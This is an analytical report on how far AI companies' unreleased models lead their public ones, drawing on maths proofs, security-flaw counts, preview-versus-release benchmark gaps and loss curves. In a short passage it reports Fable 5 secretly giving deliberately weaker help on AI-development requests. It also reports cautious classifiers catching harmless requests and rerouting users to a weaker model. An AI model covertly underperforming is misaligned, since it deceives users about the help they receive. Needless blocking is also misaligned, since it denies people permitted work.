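OpenAI estimates that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total at the prices of its public model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison read this as the cost of each solution, but OpenAI's wording refers to all ten together, or about $200 each. That is cheap, but the figure apparently leaves out Astra's failures, whose number OpenAI had not disclosed. If Astra solved one problem in ten and a failure cost as much as a success, each solution would have cost about $2,000. Failures may well cost more, because a model that is stuck can use up its whole budget.

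As thezvi noted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, nobody knew how much better Astra was than Fable and Sol at major open mathematics problems. At $200 a problem, outsiders could afford to try Sol on the same ones. But the solutions were now online, so a fair test needed a model with no web access and training data that predated them.

### Navier–Stokes at a cost of millions

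On 8 September OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, nobody had known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could develop a singularity, a point at which the equations stop giving finite answers. The question was one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that such a flow can develop a singularity, and published the proof in Lean as well as in prose.

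According to OpenAI's account, which Willison quotes, the company heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved. It set agents (copies of a model that act on their own) to work on all the open ones and a few other important problems. OpenAI says the proof arrived about 88 hours after the first agents started. By then they had sent 2.7 million messages and produced some 130 billion tokens of output on Navier–Stokes alone, out of about 300 billion on all the problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company used 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars on computing. If every agent had worked for the whole 88 hours, that would equal about 100 years of work by a single agent.

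The proof is weaker evidence about the gap because the agents used 130 billion tokens to find it. GPT-6 Astra, released while they were working, translated the finished argument into Lean in 17 hours. Finding a proof is usually much harder than translating one, but a fair comparison would give Astra the same number of tokens. The rumours may also have helped by giving OpenAI a reason to believe that at least some of the problems were within reach, which earlier mathematicians did not have.

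OpenAI also published a chart comparing the two models on a selected set of open mathematical problems. *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, gives the internal model's best result as nearly 48% of problems solved, about three times Astra's best, which puts Astra's at about 16%. Both models attempted the same problems, and OpenAI published the chart within a week of Astra's release, so it comes close to measuring the capability gap in mathematics on a single date.

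But OpenAI selected the problems. If it included some because the new model had already solved them, the chart exaggerates the lead. The threefold ratio may also make the gap look larger than it is. If Astra had a 16% chance of solving each problem and its attempts were independent, it would solve about 50% of the problems within four attempts (1 − 0.84⁴), slightly more than the internal model's 48%. In practice, four attempts would probably not be enough, because a model that fails once will often fail again in the same way, and Astra's best score may already include several attempts.

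Training of the internal model began on 28 August, eight days before the proof, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. This is apparently the large run that OpenAI had mentioned restarting when it announced its decision on Astra's cyber threshold. Eight days is short for pretraining, so the company presumably started from a model it already had. By 21 September the new model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems.

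### 372 problems out of 4,000

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same internal model, with results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it said it had given the model. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. This release is much better evidence than the Navier–Stokes proof of what the model can do without a huge budget or constant help.

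The model produced 372 results from 4,000 problems, a rate of about 9%. Readers need to know how many problems were tried because a company that published only its successes could announce 372 results in the same words whether the model had tried 400 problems or 40,000. The model that needed only 400 would be far more capable. A mathematician with a similar problem could also use the rate to estimate that the model has about a one in eleven chance of making progress on it.

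"Progress" can mean less than a full solution. TechSpot notes that OpenAI reported advances related to three of the five Millennium problems still open, which did not mean it had solved all three. The share of problems the model solved outright is therefore below 9%.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. The withdrawals amount to 0.4% of the manuscripts, but that figure covers only errors found in the first day. OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for many of the results, but mathematicians have to check the rest by reading them.

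The same internal model scored 48% on OpenAI's selected problems in September and 9% on the 4,000. It is unlikely to have got worse in a month, so the difference must come mostly from the problems, the budgets and what OpenAI counted as success. Outsiders can therefore learn little about the gap from a pass rate unless the flagship has attempted the same problems under the same conditions. If Astra could make progress on 3% of the 4,000, it would produce 120 results. That would also be an impressive release, and outsiders who saw only the count might not guess that Astra's success rate was a third of the internal model's.

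Outsiders could rerun some of the problems on Astra, which was already on sale when OpenAI published the October results. A fair sample would have to come from all 4,000 problems. Using only the 372 that the internal model solved would be unfair to Astra, because the internal model would score 100% by definition, even if it solved some by luck, and the sample would exclude any problems that only Astra could solve.

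Many mathematicians would prefer that companies not produce this kind of evidence. An advisory group OpenAI consulted on how to publish its results asked AI developers to stop testing proprietary models on advanced mathematical problems. Its members objected to receiving proofs from a system they could not examine, and OpenAI had released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. OpenAI declined, arguing that it needed such tests to develop better tools, and said it was working to release the model. If developers had followed the advice, mathematicians would have had to handle fewer proofs from closed systems, but the public would have lost one of its few ways to see what those systems can do.

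### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, announced the proof on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis puts a tight limit on how far the count of primes below a given number can differ from a standard estimate. Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than people have written in total. Independent mathematicians ran several proof-checking programs on the proof the day after the announcement and found every step valid.

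The Clay Mathematics Institute called the proof historic but has not awarded the prize. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026), the prize rules require that mathematicians understand and broadly accept a proof, in addition to its being correct. To judge the model's ability, it is enough to know that the proof is correct.

Human help is a bigger complication. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account. After starting in a simpler mathematical setting, he directed the search towards another in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He says that a crucial suggestion in the later part of the argument came from Claude. Nobody can divide the credit exactly between a strong model and an expert who had been drawn to the problem since he was a student. To measure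 the gap between the models, Alpöge would have had to work just as hard with a public version of Claude, without knowing what he learned from the research version.

The proof gives some idea of how far public expectations had fallen behind the models. Williams reports that superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. They may have underestimated people as well as models. Alessandro Maria Masullo had already shared a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, with other mathematicians, who are still checking it.

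### Software flaws after Project Glasswing

Security flaws are more numerous than famous theorems, so they can be counted before and after a model arrives. Epoch AI counted the flaws rated "High" or "Critical" that 21 notable organisations recorded in the CVE system, a standard public register. All 21 had used Mythos Preview to secure their software. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026, the month Project Glasswing began, and 262% above it in May. Epoch expected both figures to grow because flaws take time to reach the register.

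Either a much better model or much more searching could explain the timing. A 3.6-fold rise in flaws found could come from spending 3.6 times as much on the search with a model no better than the last one. Spending must have risen a lot, because Glasswing gave its members free credits and OpenAI was running its own security program, Daybreak. But the organisations would have found fewer flaws per dollar once they had found the easiest ones.

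Reports from Glasswing's partners provide a little evidence. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite security researchers but said the model had not found entirely new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that several AI models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of penetration testing (simulated attacks by hired experts) in under three weeks, so its report is evidence about AI in general. Amazon's cloud division made the most relevant comparison, saying that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models, but gave no measure of how much better.

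A startup called AISLE tested whether weaker models could do the same work. It reports that even some small open models, which anyone can download, recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. Anthropic's examples would be poor evidence of a gap if the small models could also have found those flaws from scratch. Whether the test shows this depends on how much code AISLE gave the models, because recognising a flaw in a short passage is much easier than finding it among millions of lines. It also depends on how often the models raise false alarms, since a model that called every passage dangerous would recognise every flaw but be useless.

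The best-known evidence against a large jump in ability comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl and reported four others that turned out not to be real. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems at a more advanced level than the tools he had used before. But curl is a poor test, because it is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world and several AI scanners had already checked it. If hardly any flaws were left, even a far better model would have found hardly any.

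Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too. It thinks the advantage lies more in judging how serious a flaw is and in raising fewer false alarms. The curl maintainers and the internet company Cloudflare both remarked on how few false alarms there were. That seems inconsistent with the rate of four out of five at curl, but may reflect how bad other tools are. The improvement probably comes from Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits, where outside tests found a much clearer advance. Exploiting a flaw proves that it is real, so engineers waste less time on false reports.

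### A fair test at equal cost

Developers have spent such different amounts on these searches that nobody can rank the models by what they found. OpenAI spent about $200 on each of Astra's ten solutions and millions on Navier–Stokes. In July, Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens to look for cryptographic weaknesses with Mythos Preview, and someone prompted the model to do "proper research" rather than pick "low hanging fruit", as Willison reports.

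A fair test would use problems or programs chosen without regard to either model's results. The flagship and the unreleased model would get the same budget, tools and instructions, with no hints from staff. The testers would count every attempt and record false alarms as well as successes. Experts would grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. In software tests, each model would search its own untouched copy of the code, so that neither could benefit from the other's discoveries.

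Comparing two models at equal cost can give a different result from comparing them at an equal number of attempts. Anthropic charged five times as much for Mythos Preview as for Opus 4.6, so if the two use similar numbers of tokens, one attempt with Mythos Preview costs as much as five with Opus. Suppose Mythos Preview finds a certain flaw in 40% of its attempts and Opus 4.6 in only 10%. If the attempts are independent, Opus has a 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, chance of finding the flaw at least once in five attempts. The two models would then be about equally likely to find it for the same money, although Mythos Preview is four times as likely to find it in a single attempt.

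Results per attempt better match what people mean by a more capable model, while results per dollar matter more to an attacker or a company deciding which model to buy. The cost should include the time people spend checking reports, because five runs produce more of them than one. Counting that time would favour Mythos Preview if Epoch is right about the model's false alarms.

The testers should also repeat the comparison with several budgets. If Opus caught up with ten times the budget, the gap would be mostly a matter of cost. It would be much stronger evidence of a difference in ability if Opus never found certain flaws at any budget. Costs are harder to compare when a model isn't for sale and so has no price, and OpenAI dealt with this by quoting the prices of Sol and hours of ChatGPT Pro. Glasswing's partners didn't have this problem in April, because they could buy both Mythos Preview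 and Opus 4.6 at known prices. They also had large amounts of their own code to search.

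## Comparing what was previewed with what was released

Once a model is on sale, anyone who pays can run tests that only the developer and its invited testers could run before. Outsiders can then check the claims made at the preview, provided the released model is the one the company showed. Often the two differ slightly, so each comparison has to begin with what changed between preview and release.

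### o3

OpenAI previewed o3 on 20 December 2024 with scores far above those of earlier models on two tests. The first, ARC-AGI-1, is a set of grid puzzles that people find easy but earlier language models almost always failed. GPT-4o had scored 5%. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the puzzles, tested o3 on 100 private ones. It scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power, which ARC Prize called a "step-function increase in AI capabilities" (*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024). The second test, FrontierMath, is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI had commissioned from mathematicians. OpenAI ran that test itself and announced a score of 25.2%, compared with about 2% for competing models, The Decoder reported.

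OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and within a week both organisations had tested the version on sale.

| Test | Preview, December 2024 | Release, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, lower setting tested | 75.7% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-1, higher setting tested | 87.5% | 53% |
| FrontierMath | 25.2% (OpenAI's test) | About 10% (Epoch AI's test) |

The settings in the two columns do not correspond, but no choice of rows shows the released model scoring as high as the preview. At the setting where it scored 53%, the released model failed to return an answer for seven of the 100 puzzles, which ARC Prize marked wrong. Even if all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) also describes an attempt at the highest setting, where the model returned only 37 answers, 82% of them correct. ARC Prize left that result off its leaderboard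 because the answers that came back first tended to be for easier puzzles. Depending on the other 63 puzzles, the full score could have been between 30% and 93%.

Part of the drop came from reduced computing power. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released model did not offer the preview's level of computing power. In December, o3 made six attempts at each puzzle in the cheaper run and 1,024 in the expensive one. ARC Prize's token totals work out to about 56,000 per attempt in both runs, so the extra computing power went into more attempts rather than longer reasoning. At the prices OpenAI later charged for o3-pro, the cheaper run cost $26 a puzzle and the expensive one $4,560. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle.

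OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was also a different model from the preview. The preview handled only text, while the released model also accepted images and was tuned for chat and other products. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said that the company had made it cheaper to run and "more useful in general", according to Candid.Technology. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles, but did not train the released model on them directly. Those puzzles are meant for training, so this was not cheating, but ARC Prize had no version of the preview without that training for comparison. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each of the three changes contributed to the released model's lower score.

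The difference on FrontierMath is a little easier to explain. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons why its results differ from OpenAI's. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, more computing power, or a different set of problems. OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch used 290. OpenAI's score of 25.2% means that o3 solved about 45 of the 180. Even if all 180 were among Epoch's 290 and o3 could solve none of the others, it would still have scored about 16%, well above the 10% that Epoch measured. So the change of problems probably can't explain the whole difference, and the scaffold, the computing power or the model itself must account for the rest.

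OpenAI had been fairly open about the computing power. BusinessGhana quotes OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, saying in December that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that OpenAI let it use a lot of computing power on each question. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, pointed out that the announcement gave two very different scores for o3, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. The model on sale scored about the same as the lower figure. Glazer also doubted that the public had any way to reach the higher scores.

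Anyone who took 25% as a forecast of what customers would get therefore overestimated it by a factor of about two and a half, although OpenAI had reported a figure close to the right one. The higher score may still have been a fair measure of what an unreleased system could do if enough money was spent on running it. On 10 June 2025, OpenAI gave subscribers to its Pro plan some of the missing thinking time by releasing o3-pro, a version of o3 designed to think longer.

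OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had exclusive access to some of it, which the public learned only on the day of the o3 preview. That is a reason for caution about the December score, though Epoch did not list it among the likely causes of the difference. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 revision of the benchmark that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, so scores on the new version can't be compared with either o3 score.

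### The olympiad model's successor

OpenAI never put the model that reached gold-medal standard in July 2025 on sale in its original form. Jerry Tworek, an OpenAI researcher, promised a "much better version" in the coming months, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*. When Gary Marcus asked whether it would replace the GPT-5 series or be a specialist model, Tworek answered that OpenAI had never released a narrowly focused model and that public releases now needed a lot of polish. He also warned that the new version would fix only some of current models' limitations.

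He gave no product name, date or score, so it is hard to say which later model, if any, was the one he was promising. It is easier to trace when the ability reached the public. OpenAI's public model GPT-5.4 got almost full marks on the US olympiad of March 2026, which also requires written proofs. The contests and graders were different, but the public could evidently buy proof-writing of roughly that standard within about nine months of the 2025 claim. By then OpenAI was trying newer internal models on research problems, so its public models were still behind its internal ones.

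Customers' impressions would have been a poor check on the promise. The Decoder points out that better mathematical ability hardly changes how most people use AI. OpenAI has observed that many users no longer notice real improvements, because ordinary language tasks have become too easy to reveal them.

### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, when it released two smaller models, Scout and Maverick. Behemoth was still in training, but Meta published scores for it and said it beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests. Meta then postponed the release and never made the model public, so outsiders could not repeat the tests. Some of its ability reached the public indirectly, because Meta had used Behemoth as a teacher in training Maverick, a form of distillation.

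Behemoth is a reason to be careful with the other cases. Companies are probably more likely to drop a disappointing model than one that does well, so a comparison limited to released models will make previews seem more reliable than they are.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic made its April claims about Mythos Preview, but Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which followed in June, were two configurations of a new model with the same weights (the numbers set in training). In its launch post, Anthropic told Mythos Preview users that they would find Mythos 5 "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" Mythos Preview in most cases. Mythos 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 40% of Mythos Preview's price. On cyber tests, it scored far above Opus 4.8 but only modestly above Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's system card. When Fable 5 produces the answer itself, it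 is therefore a reasonable stand-in for Mythos Preview, which the public could not try in April.

Classifiers check each request to Fable 5. If they detect cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or an attempt at distillation, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Another classifier covers work on building advanced AI models. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious, so they also catch harmless requests. In Anthropic's cyber tests with blocking turned on and nobody trying to evade the safeguards, Fable 5 made no progress.

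Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no hand-over, and that in those sessions Fable 5 was effectively as good as Mythos 5. That figure is an average across all users. If most of the sessions with a hand-over belong to biologists and security engineers, those users are mostly getting Opus 4.8 while paying for Fable 5.

The hand-overs also complicate outside testing. Suppose Mythos 5 would score 80% on a test and Opus 4.8 would score 60%, and a tenth of the questions set off the classifiers. If the flagged questions are of average difficulty, Fable 5 will score 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 60, or 78%. If the tester has set it to refuse flagged questions instead, it will score 72%. Both scores are below the 80% that the same underlying model would get without the classifiers.

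*Behold Mythos!* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, put Fable 5 four points ahead of Opus 4.8 on its Intelligence Index, with hand-overs turned on. The paper also reports that Fable 5 set records on several harder tests in coding, physics and other fields, but came only 15th on a measure of how often a model admits ignorance rather than giving a wrong answer. These results are consistent with Anthropic's claim that its new class of model was clearly better than Opus. They do not confirm the size of the leap announced in April, because the index uses different units from Anthropic's and the comparison is with Opus 4.8, which was itself better than Opus 4.6.

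In biology, partners could probably use a much stronger model than the public could. In a blind comparison of molecular biology hypotheses, Anthropic's scientists preferred those from Mythos 5 to those from Opus-class models about 80% of the time. Fable 5 routed most biology questions to an Opus model, so even after the release, ordinary customers usually got their biology answers from the class of model the scientists had rated lower.

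For the first two days, Anthropic had Fable 5 give deliberately weaker help with requests about building advanced AI, without telling the user. Developers and researchers objected strongly, and by 11 June Anthropic had replaced the hidden limit with an open hand-over to an Opus model. Anyone who tested Fable 5 on such work before the change could have mistaken the weakened answers for its real ability.

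### Degrees of release

"Released" can therefore describe different kinds of access. Members of Project Glasswing got the June model without its cyber safeguards. Anthropic also planned a programme to give biologists the model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones. Everyone else got it with all the safeguards, and Anthropic required that all their traffic be stored for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It planned to include Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions until 22 June and charge extra after that, but the US government's restrictions interrupted the offer after three days.

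OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in stages, so it has at least three release dates, depending on the customer. Ruberry reports that selected organisations got early access so that businesses could deal with vulnerabilities. According to Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, the model began to reach Business customers and people on the $100 and $200 monthly Pro plans a day after the launch, while other paying customers had to wait a little longer.

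It is uncertain whether customers got the version of Astra that had solved the ten mathematics problems. OpenAI had used an internal version, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) describes Astra as a family of models. As with o3, the shared name does not establish that the released model is the one previewed.

Because of these restrictions, a release may close the capability gap for some tasks and leave it open for others. Fable 5 gave the public nearly everything that Anthropic's partners had for most coding, but almost nothing new for cyberattacks. On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, a user whose requests all triggered Fable 5's classifiers would still have been at the level of Opus 4.8, which scored little more than half as high as Mythos Preview.

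### Versions 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic kept the paired names for versions 5.1 and 5.2, with Fable for general use and Mythos for restricted use. The first pair was one model with two sets of safeguards, but the names alone do not establish that the later pairs were too. Fable 5.1 was on sale by early September at the same price as Fable 5, but by 23 September METR had judged the unreleased Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above it.

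*Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5, which Anthropic released after Fable 5, cost less and did better at many tasks, including searching for information as an agent, where it scored 90.8%. A newer model from the lower Opus tier had overtaken the Mythos class at some kinds of work, which customers would not have expected from the names.

### How long the public waited

Measuring the lag between a model's internal use and its public release requires both dates, and companies rarely publish the first. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) cites OpenAI's GPT-4 system card as evidence that the model was available inside the company for six months before its release in March 2023. The paper adds that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also appear to have been used internally before their public release. Anthropic gave an exact date for when Mythos Preview became available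 internally.

| Model | From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Availability inside OpenAI | Public release, March 2023 | About 6 months |
| o3 | Preview, 20 December 2024 | Release of a different version, 16 April 2025 | 117 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use, 24 February 2026 | Announcement and restricted preview, 7 April 2026 | 42 days |
| First Mythos-class model for the public | Internal use of Mythos Preview, 24 February 2026 | General release of Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 105 days |
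| Astra | First published results, 1 August 2026 | Start of release, 3 September 2026 | 33 days (not a release lag) |

The rows in the table measure different things, so they are not good evidence that the wait is getting shorter. Only the GPT-4 row is strictly a release lag. The 105 days run from the first use of Mythos Preview, which never reached general availability, to the release of Fable 5, which came from a later model. They measure how long the public waited for that class of ability.

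The 33-day gap for Astra is counted from the day OpenAI published results, rather than from when its staff began using the model. The model must have existed earlier in some form, since it had already solved the problems and helped write up the solutions. The count also ends with a release to selected organisations. If the internal version counts as the same model, the real lag started earlier and ended later.

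Even an exact starting date can be misleading. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's account of Opus 4.6, in which staff used several snapshots late in training and more of them adopted the model over time. A lag counted from the first snapshot includes time when the model was unfinished and perhaps no better than the flagship. The date for Mythos Preview also refers to an early version.

The table leaves out models that are still unreleased or will never be released, such as Behemoth and OpenAI's internal research prototype. Lists of past releases therefore tend to make the usual wait look too short. For example, if a company released one model after 100 days and has held another back for 300 days so far, the average lag for its released models is 100 days, but the average across both models is already 200 days and rising.

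The lag between preview and release depends on more than how long a model takes to finish. Anthropic's product head, Dianne Na Penn, told Fortune that the company was releasing Fable 5 in June because it had become more confident in its safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, notes that the release came just over a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public. Both may have affected the timing, and a company could shorten its next lag without preparing its models any faster.

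### The same wait with a larger gap

When progress speeds up, the capability gap between the public flagship and the best unreleased model can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. METR's time horizon can be used to calculate the size of this gap. If the horizon doubles every *d* months and the flagship is *L* months behind, the unreleased model's horizon is 2^(*L*/*d*) times as long as the flagship's.

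METR researchers whom Pistillo quotes found that the horizon doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, with a wait of 105 days, or about 3.5 months, the unreleased model's horizon would be 1.4 times as long as the flagship's. At the more recent rate, a doubling every 3.6 months, it would be 1.9 times as long. If the flagship could complete eight-hour tasks half the time, the unreleased model could do the same with tasks of about 11 hours at the slower rate and between 15 and 16 hours at the faster one. At the faster rate, the company would have to shorten the wait to 54 days to bring the ratio back to 1.4.

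The gap in hours grows even if progress does not speed up. With a doubling every seven months and the same 105-day lag, a flagship with an 8-hour horizon is about 3 hours behind the stronger model, and one with an 80-hour horizon is about 33 hours behind. In both cases, the stronger model's horizon is about 1.4 times the flagship's. Anyone who says a constant lag has produced a growing gap should therefore specify whether they mean the ratio or the difference.

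These calculations assume smooth progress, but models arrive one at a time. The gap usually shrinks on the day of a release and widens again when the company finishes a better model, which can happen quickly. Two days after OpenAI released Astra, agents using its next internal model had the Navier–Stokes proof, while many paying customers were still waiting for Astra.

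## Company figures on internal progress, and inspectors given inside access

A company can show its research progress without releasing or naming a model. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published measurements that included unreleased, unannounced models, and METR reported on eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. Outsiders can check very little of the evidence behind these figures.

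### What pretraining loss measures

During pretraining, a model predicts the next token of a text over and over again. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text that it did not see in training, so a lower loss is better. For each token, the tester looks up the probability that the model had given to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

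loss = −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

If a model gave the right token a probability of 1/4 every time, its loss would be ln 4, or about 1.39. Its perplexity, which is the same quantity before taking the logarithm, would be 4, the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that OpenAI reports the logarithm, so the company's "log-perplexity" is the loss.

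Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks loss captures most of what matters. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that AI techniques mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a good compressor. Predicting a text and compressing it are equivalent, because a program that predicts well needs to store only the corrections to its predictions. Loss also has practical advantages. It does not saturate as easily as a benchmark, and a company can measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards. OpenAI was already using it years ago. According to Weights & Biases, which sells software for tracking training runs, the team behind GPT-4.5 insisted on using loss as a core measure rather than task-based benchmarks.

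### OpenAI's curve

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. He wanted developers to agree not to cross common limits, based partly on loss, until they could better understand and monitor their models. He acknowledged that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, and this disadvantage to OpenAI is a reason to believe the figures.

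*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) says the data cover 13 models, all tested on the same held-out code from OpenAI's codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship at the time, and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

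The difference between the last two is 0.029. Cotra and colleagues found that OpenAI's loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. At the recent rate, the unreleased model was about ten weeks ahead of the flagship, a lead that would have taken 16 months at the old rate. Ten weeks is the better estimate because both models come from the fast period, but the 16-month figure gives an idea of how much more progress OpenAI now makes in ten weeks.

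Nobody knows how to convert a loss difference of 0.029 into tasks that one model can do and the other can't. Pachocki reports that groundbreaking results in mathematics began at a loss of about 0.76, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If loss kept falling at the 2026 rate, OpenAI would get from its November model to 0.70 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four months. But as the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

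The curve's shape has also raised doubts. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post by thezvi on Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that GPT-5.2's loss was barely better than GPT-4's, despite almost three years between them. Either nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training, or something is wrong with the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its held-out dataset is small.

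A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may have distorted the figures. OpenAI switched to one with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a line of code has 10 tokens and a model's total loss on it is 10, an average of 1.0 per token. If a new tokenizer cuts the same line into 8 tokens and the total stays at 10, the average rises to 1.25, and an equally good model looks worse. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the models improved more during the flat stretch than the figures show. The change would not explain the steep fall in 2026.

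### Anthropic's curve and its unreleased models

Anthropic replied twelve days later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own losses from Claude 1 onwards. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and his charts also gave scores on the AECI, the company's capability index, including scores for three models that the public had never been able to use. These are the figures from June 2026 onwards, as 机器之心 reports them:

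| Date in 2026 | Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| August | Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| August | Unreleased model | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| September | Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| September | Unreleased model | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Autumn | Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| November | Unreleased model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The November model was 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic was selling. This is the most direct published measurement of a capability gap since Anthropic compared Opus 4.7 with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's public models gained 4.7 points in the two to three months between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so 6.9 points is roughly three or four months of progress at that pace. Kaplan confirmed that the model with the lowest loss was the strongest one then in use inside the company. A stronger one may have been in training.

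In August the unreleased model was 1.2 points ahead of Fable 5.1, and in September the next unreleased model was 4.4 points ahead of Opus 5.5, so the gap apparently grew. The August difference is too small to mean much, though, because Anthropic's range for Mythos Preview's score was more than six points wide.

In April, Opus 4.7 was about four months behind Mythos Preview at the rate of progress before then. Measured in time, the public was therefore about as far behind in November as in April. The gaps in index points are harder to compare, because Anthropic seems to have refitted the index. Mythos 5 scored 161.29 in June, and Fable 5, which has the same weights, now scores 169.9.

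The charts also include OpenAI's public models, with GPT-6.2 Astra at 176.4. Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in the configurations on sale, so Fable 5.2's three-point lead over Astra may be partly due to the test conditions. Anthropic had no index score for OpenAI's unreleased model.

### Why 0.225 and 0.732 cannot be compared

Anthropic's loss of 0.225 does not mean that its unreleased model predicts text three times as well as OpenAI's. Each company measures loss on its own code, and code full of routine passages is easier to predict. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), the companies also use different units. Loss per character is much lower than loss per token, because a token usually contains several characters.

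oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that only the slopes of the two curves can be compared. Even that needs care, because a change of units shrinks a slope as much as it shrinks the values. It is safer to compare how much each company's slope changed. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year between Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and at a yearly rate of about 0.043 between Mythos Preview in April 2026 and the unreleased model in November. That is about two and a half times as fast, compared with seven times at OpenAI. The calculation for Anthropic uses only the end points, so it is rough, but OpenAI's pretraining does seem to have sped up more.

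A shared test set would solve much of this problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily build one and test every company's models on it.

### Similar loss, different ability

Kaplan's main objection to using loss as a limit is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. His own figures illustrate this well:

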